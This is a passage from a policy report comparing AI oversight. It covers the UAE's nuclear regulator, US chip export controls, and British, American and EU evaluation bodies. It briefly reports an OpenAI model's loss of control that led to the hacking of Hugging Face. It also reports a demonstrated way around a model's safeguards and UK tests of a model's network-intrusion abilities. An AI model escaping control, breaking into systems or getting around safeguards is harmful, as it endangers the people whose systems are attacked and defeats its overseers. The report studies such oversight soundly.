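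The best account of FANR's early years is the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011), by 13 regulatory experts from 12 countries. FANR's first director general, William Travers, was an American who had run the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He recruited experienced regulators from abroad, who did the immediate work and trained young Emiratis. By September 2011 FANR had 128 employees and many vacancies. The IAEA team considered the high proportion of expatriates a temporary solution but also a vulnerability.

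Contractors supplied about 18 person-years of work on the construction licence, half of the review effort. FANR's senior staff assessed that work and took responsibility for the final safety reports. The regulator also created a chief scientist post to help resolve disputes between experts. The IAEA team judged that FANR could tell good work from bad.

FANR's legal position was strong. It alone could grant or revoke licences, enter a site at any time, and demand any information it needed, including suppliers' trade secrets. It had no link to any body that promoted nuclear power. The law also required it to take account of IAEA safety standards. South Korean rules were similar enough to American ones that FANR could write its own more quickly.

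To replace the expatriates, the government paid for 166 students, who had to work for five years at either the regulator or the nuclear company. The two offered comparable terms, so graduates did not have to accept lower pay to become inspectors. By February 2026 FANR had 245 employees, 79% Emirati, according to Aletihad's *UAE met nuclear non-proliferation obligations, 78% of inspectors UAE nationals* (2026). FANR had carried out 36 inspections at Barakah, which took almost 1,300 person-days. Its director general, Christer Viktorsson, was still a foreigner. Gulf Today's *FANR shows UAE's leadership in nuclear knowledge management* (2025) reports IAEA advice on passing knowledge from experienced to newer staff, which suggests that the handover is still under way.

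International reviewers have generally been impressed. When an IAEA team returned in 2015, FANR and the government had addressed 43 of the 48 findings from 2011 (IAEA, 2015). But the government had not finished setting up a system of fines, which would have strengthened FANR's enforcement. In 2018 another IAEA team praised the competence of the Emirati professionals it met and noted that some work remained before the first reactor could operate. A separate team examined the plant itself in 2017, and the operator had dealt with all of that team's findings by 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA finds operational safety enhanced at UAE plant* (2022).

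These reviews are better evidence than a government's description of itself, because foreign specialists inspected the work and named its faults. But the UAE invited the reviewers, and they mostly compared its laws, staff and procedures with IAEA standards. In 2011 they asked whether FANR would delay the programme if it was not satisfied, and its managers said safety would come first. The first reactor started three years late, largely because its operators needed more preparation, but outsiders can't tell how much of the delay FANR forced. The IAEA director general's more recent praise for the response to an incident at Barakah is weaker evidence, because Gulf Today's *IAEA chief praises UAE nuclear safety and incident resilience* (2026) relays it from a meeting of FANR's own board.

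The UAE seems to have succeeded in bringing in expertise from abroad and passing much of it on to its own citizens. It did this as an autocracy rushing to build a national project, so neither autocracy nor central direction rules out a capable regulator.

### Could the UAE do the same for AI?

| What helped the nuclear regulator | Position for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| International standards that the law could adopt | No agreed tests or thresholds for dangerous capabilities |
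| Experienced regulators to hire from abroad | Few people anywhere have regulated a frontier model |
| A reactor design with established foreign rules behind it | No comparable body of design rules |
| Legal separation from the promoter | SDAIA and the UAE's federal authority both promote AI |
| Regular review by outside experts | No equivalent of the IAEA |
| Eleven years between the law and the first start-up | A new generation of models within months |

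The biggest difference is that AI oversight lacks an agreed standard. FANR's foreign staff could disagree with a powerful state company by citing a rule that their employer had written into law. Rasheed's *UAE showcases nuclear safety progress at international review meeting* describes another source of pressure, a binding convention under which countries submit nuclear safety reports for others to review. An AI evaluator in Abu Dhabi would have to defend a judgement that other experts might dispute to people who could end the evaluator's contract. The evaluator's position would be much closer to that of Jones's advisers.

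Hiring AI evaluators would also be harder than hiring nuclear inspectors. Travers could recruit people who had spent decades inspecting reactors for governments and had no stake in the Korean design, while most experts on frontier models work for developers. Gulf states can match developers' salaries better than most governments can, but a large salary on a short contract also gives an evaluator more to lose by reporting problems.

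The UAE could copy other parts of its nuclear oversight model by decree. It could separate an AI evaluation body from the federal authority and G42, give it FANR's powers to demand information, and pay the graduates it hires as much as G42 pays its own. It could invite evaluators from several foreign institutes to repeat the body's tests and publish their criticisms. None of this requires a settled international standard, and the nuclear programme shows that Emirati officials know how to do it.

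### Oversight through American chips

The US Commerce Department currently has more leverage over Gulf AI than any other outside body. Gulf data centres run largely on American chips, and exporters need the department's permission to ship the most advanced ones.

1. A chipmaker or cloud company applies to send chips to a data centre in the Gulf.
2. The department sets conditions, typically on physical security, ownership, permitted users and reporting. One of the main aims is to keep the chips and their computing power from China.
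3. The operator screens its customers, guards the site and keeps records.
4. If the operator breaks the conditions, Washington can impose penalties or refuse the next shipment.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports to G42 and HUMAIN, each equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to strict security and reporting requirements. If each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% of that capacity goes to useful work, 35,000 of them could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days. South Korea's special safety duties begin at that amount of training computation. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE is known to have a similar threshold in law.

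Foreign cloud operators provide another check. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the two companies gave the US and UAE governments assurances about security and responsible use. G42 also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and Microsoft's president joined G42's board. A cloud operator can see who rents its machines and how much computing they use, and it can cut off a customer. Its managers abroad may know more about what is running in a Gulf state than that state's own officials do.

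These controls help with access and enforcement, but they do little for evaluation. An approved customer could obey every security rule while training a model that helps with biological weapons. The controls also don't cover an open-weight model that a company downloads and runs on older or smaller machines. Many of their exact terms are secret, and they protect American interests first, which can differ from the safety of people in Riyadh or Doha.

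American leverage over the UAE may also be changing. In July 2026 Washington decided to raise the country's export status. The chief executive of Core42, G42's cloud company, said this would strengthen AI security, though he has an obvious interest in easier access to chips (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). If the new status means fewer individual licences, American officials will have fewer chances to review projects before the chips arrive.

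In November the UAE and Qatar joined the United States and seven other countries in signing a declaration on protecting sensitive technology from unauthorised transfer or misuse (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The United States could go further and make safety tests a condition of export, for example by requiring its own evaluators to examine any very large model trained on licensed chips. The Gulf states would then get frontier models tested without hiring evaluators, but they would have to rely on the United States to tell them the results.

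## How good is oversight where governments rely on industry?

The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all leave most safety testing to developers, but their public bodies differ greatly in staffing and legal power. Britain has many technical staff but little legal power. The EU has strong legal powers, though it may have too few people to use them. The American testing centre is small and depends on voluntary access, and the White House has intervened with whatever powers it could find. A Gulf state that relied on American evaluators would depend on this centre, which lost two directors between April and July 2026.

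| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | AI Office |
| Host | Science ministry | Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Staff | About 200, with more than 100 in technical jobs | No confirmed figure | More than 125 in 2025, including people who promote AI |
| Budget | £100 million to start its forerunner in 2023 | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 | No confirmed figure |
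| Top pay | About £145,000 for technical staff (2025) | About $250,000 across the federal government | No confirmed figure |
| Access to models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | Legal right since August 2026 |
| Power over a release | None | None of its own, though its parent department has used export controls | Can require changes, restrict a model or have it withdrawn |

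### Money, people and pay

The British institute recruited from several rival developers, which limits the risk of capture. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

CAISI has much less money. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal 2026, including money from a government loan, and that even a limited version of the centre would need $26 million a year. If an evaluator costs $300,000 a year with overheads, $15 million pays for 50 evaluators and leaves nothing for computing power. Congress gave CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), $55 million for AI work, including $10 million for CAISI, according to ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

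Some members of both parties want to spend more. FedScoop reports that Representative Jay Obernolte proposed raising CAISI's funding to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could say exactly what the centre needed. He called the centre's mission urgent after OpenAI disclosed a loss of control that led to the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Britain has built the stronger team without offering higher pay. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of the federal pay scales at around $250,000, above the roughly $190,000 that the British institute's job advertisements offered its most senior technical staff in 2025. British researchers may have fewer highly paid alternatives, but the institute has also offered them a larger team and a more settled mission. CAISI has no statutory basis, so an administration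 can redirect or close it without congressional approval.

The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the Commission's website, but its dual mandate meant that some worked on AI research and innovation, so its supervisory team was smaller than that. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, judged the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission was adding staff when enforcement began.

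### The Mythos evaluation

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company held it back from general release. It gave a small group of partners access through Project Glasswing. The British institute also had early access, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, and had run the same kinds of hacking test on other models since 2023.

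The AI Security Institute published its results within a week. By 14 April, the software developer Willison (2026) had written in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that they backed up Anthropic's claims. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

In "capture the flag" challenges, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

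With three successes in only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the average number of steps is a better guide to how the models compare. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, and that nobody could yet say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

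The model got stuck in Cooling Tower, a second simulation involving industrial equipment. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that the institute tested a newer version in May, which solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the corporate network simulation in 6 of 10. An official relying on the April report would have been out of date in five weeks. But the institute did learn of the new version and test it, whereas key American aviation engineers never heard that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful.

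The institute worked quickly and carefully, and it clearly stated the limits of its work. It confirmed a danger that the developer had already announced, which is easier than finding one the developer missed. Independent confirmation is still useful, because a company that sells AI can benefit from exaggerating how powerful its model is.

### What could a government have done with the finding?

The institute ended its report by advising organisations to install security updates, control access, keep good logs and use a government scheme for basic protection. Organisations can follow this advice without Anthropic's permission, so it was worth giving. But if the institute had thought even the limited release too dangerous, it could only have told Anthropic, ministers and the public.

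The American government had no licensing law for AI models in April either. It could ask Anthropic to wait or look for a power Congress had created for another purpose, and in June it looked for one.

The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers under the AI Act on 2 August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models had been required since August 2025 to notify the European Commission about them and to assess and reduce their risks. For that first year, the office could only receive information and hold what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues.

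1. It requests documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are insufficient, or if it is investigating a risk on a European scale, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access, including to source code.
3. The Commission can require the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled.
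4. It can fine a developer that does not cooperate.

WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with sales of €20 billion could owe €600 million, while South Korea's maximum is about $20,000.

The EU postponed other parts of the law. Rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, now start in December 2027, and rules for systems built into regulated products start in August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The delay does not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

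On paper, this addresses the expertise-authority gap best of the three, because the office that evaluates a model belongs to the institution that can restrict it. But the office needs evaluators as good as Britain's, and it has had its powers for only four months. The law applies to models that developers place on the European market, so it probably would not cover one that a company used internally or shared with a few American partners, as Anthropic initially did with Mythos Preview.

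### American policy in 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The administration removes CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, within days and appoints Chris Fall |
| May | CAISI announces testing agreements, and the Commerce Department later deletes a web page section about them |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity |
| June | Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing evaluations |
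| 12 June | The Commerce Department uses export controls against two Anthropic models |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| 30 June | Anthropic announces the end of the controls |
| July | GPT-5.6 gets clearance for a broad launch, and Fall resigns |
| August | The government and developers agree a voluntary framework, which stays secret |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a safety accord |
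| 3 December | The same companies agree deadlines for carrying it out |

Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. Accounts of his removal differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a Commerce Department official who said the department had decided to go in another direction while Burns was still joining. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that he had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a legal fight with the Pentagon. If the second account is right, his removal will deter other recruits from industry. Fall left after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and NIST's director took over temporarily.

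CAISI did useful work throughout. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov. Developers often gave it versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, much as Chinese companies must give the CAC accounts without added filters. This fits Asia Society's view that American government testers work more closely with developers than Chinese testers do.

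The public then lost sight of much of this work. Gizmodo, summarising The Wall Street Journal, reports that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. On 26 June Budd (2026), a Republican senator, sent *CAISI Letter* to Cairncross and the president's science adviser about the reported instruction. The pause was not complete, since NIST lists later CAISI assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. In August, though, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

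#### The June order

The order, printed as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the main technical decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking. The director uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. Developers also work with the government to choose those partners.

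The NSA has deep expertise in hacking, so it is a sensible choice for that risk. But the order does not mention CAISI by name, and its test does not cover biological weapons or loss of control. The test is classified, so outside scientists cannot check whether the threshold makes sense.

The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal website, argued that the president needed an existing law or a new one from Congress to impose licensing, and that without one the courts would have stopped him.

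#### Export controls and Anthropic

Ten days after signing the order, the administration turned to export-control law. On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models. The ban applied even inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could comply only by switching the models off for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

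Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards that amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. According to the company, the demonstration found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It had an obvious interest in saying so, and officials may have had evidence that they could not share.

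The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, along with the British institute and private testers, so one part of the administration withdrew a product that another part had examined. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the directive, but its role in the decision, if any, is unclear.

Fortune (2026) reported that the department lifted the controls after about two weeks of work with Anthropic, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said was to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The enforcement was impressive, because the developer withdrew its best product within hours, at real commercial cost. The controls were much weaker as a decision about risk, because no published threshold existed beforehand and nobody outside can say what changed by the end of June.

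OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks after the directive, having just seen what could happen to a rival. No legal order required it to do so, and it waited until July for a wider launch.

#### A licence by another name?

Commentators on the right and left concluded that the voluntary system had become compulsory. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, described it as de facto licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, agreed and warned that a president could use such a system to favour friendly companies. But it accepted that the action against Anthropic's models might have been legitimate, and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model.

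*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, describes officials deciding which companies could have early access to new models, a choice developers had previously made. It also reports a White House official's denial that the government approves releases. The denial may be legally correct, but a developer that ignored a request would risk the Commerce Department using export controls again.

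China's filing system is also in effect a licence, but companies there can read the test and the pass mark. The US government gave American developers a framework in August without publishing it, and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that smaller laboratories were unhappy about it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare, that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two should count as one opinion.

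### The September accord

On 29 September the government tried a more cooperative approach. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

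The companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to announce by then how they would introduce technical controls meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. By the same date the companies will "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

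These promises are easy to keep. A company can hire an auditor in December and give it little to examine, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Each company sets its own minimum standards and chooses its own auditor, who will probably hope to keep the contract.

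The accord could still become useful. Self-policing worked tolerably well for American nuclear utilities because a regulator could shut their plants. The threat of export controls might make AI audits work in the same way if officials said in advance which findings would trigger the controls and employed people who could understand the audit reports.

### What does reliance on industry do well?

The Mythos case supports the argument that those closest to the developers know the most. Outsiders learned within a week how a new model had performed on hacking tests. The CAC, by contrast, publishes neither test results nor refusals, and Chinese developers rarely release safety results at launch.

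Having several testers also helps. If three testers work independently and each has a 60% chance of noticing a fault, the chance that at least one notices it is about 94%. The benefit shrinks if they all use similar tests or examine the same flattering version of the model, and it disappears if none of them may publish.

The system has so far worked best when the developer wanted it to. Anthropic had already decided to hold Mythos Preview back, so the British finding met no resistance. A company racing a rival to launch might give evaluators two days, or none, and Britain could not require it to give them more time.

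### Access that someone else can take away

Britain depends on the US government as well as on developers for access to models. The June directive applied to every foreign national inside or outside the United States, so it would have covered British evaluators. If the secret American framework limits sharing with foreign governments, a British institute with 200 staff could lose access to the models it was built to test. The EU can legally demand access, but a developer facing conflicting EU and US orders might stop offering the model in Europe.

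Political turnover has done more damage in the United States than in Britain. In 2026, two directors left CAISI and the centre's reports disappeared from public view. An evaluator who saw this happen has little reason to spend years learning the job, for the reasons Gailmard and Patty give. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that the country with the best models has a vetting system with little influence over real outcomes. That is a fair description of CAISI, but the government as a whole influenced outcomes a great deal in June, mostly without any visible connection to its testing centre.

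### Where the contrast with central direction blurs

The British institute is hard to classify as either central direction or reliance on industry. Its evaluators are public employees who design their own tests, keep their own records and can contradict a developer. A centrally directed government that wanted competent oversight would build something very similar. Britain still relies on companies for access and for people they have already trained, but it no longer needs them to interpret the results.

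The American government has relied on industry but is moving towards central direction. Axios' *AI+ Government* described its interventions as a "shadow AI policy" made case by case without clear rules. In a few months officials withdrew one company's models, delayed another's and began to choose who could use new ones first. They gained the kind of authority that Chinese regulators have, but they have no published procedure like the Chinese one.

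Parliament could give the British institute a legal right of access and a say over releases in a single act, while China's internet regulator would need years to assemble a team of evaluators comparable to the institute's. But a British veto would cover only the British market. A developer could launch elsewhere, and a dangerous model could still be used to attack British networks from abroad. Developers would find the EU market harder to abandon, so an EU recall order would be more effective than a British veto if the AI Office had evaluators like Britain's to justify it.
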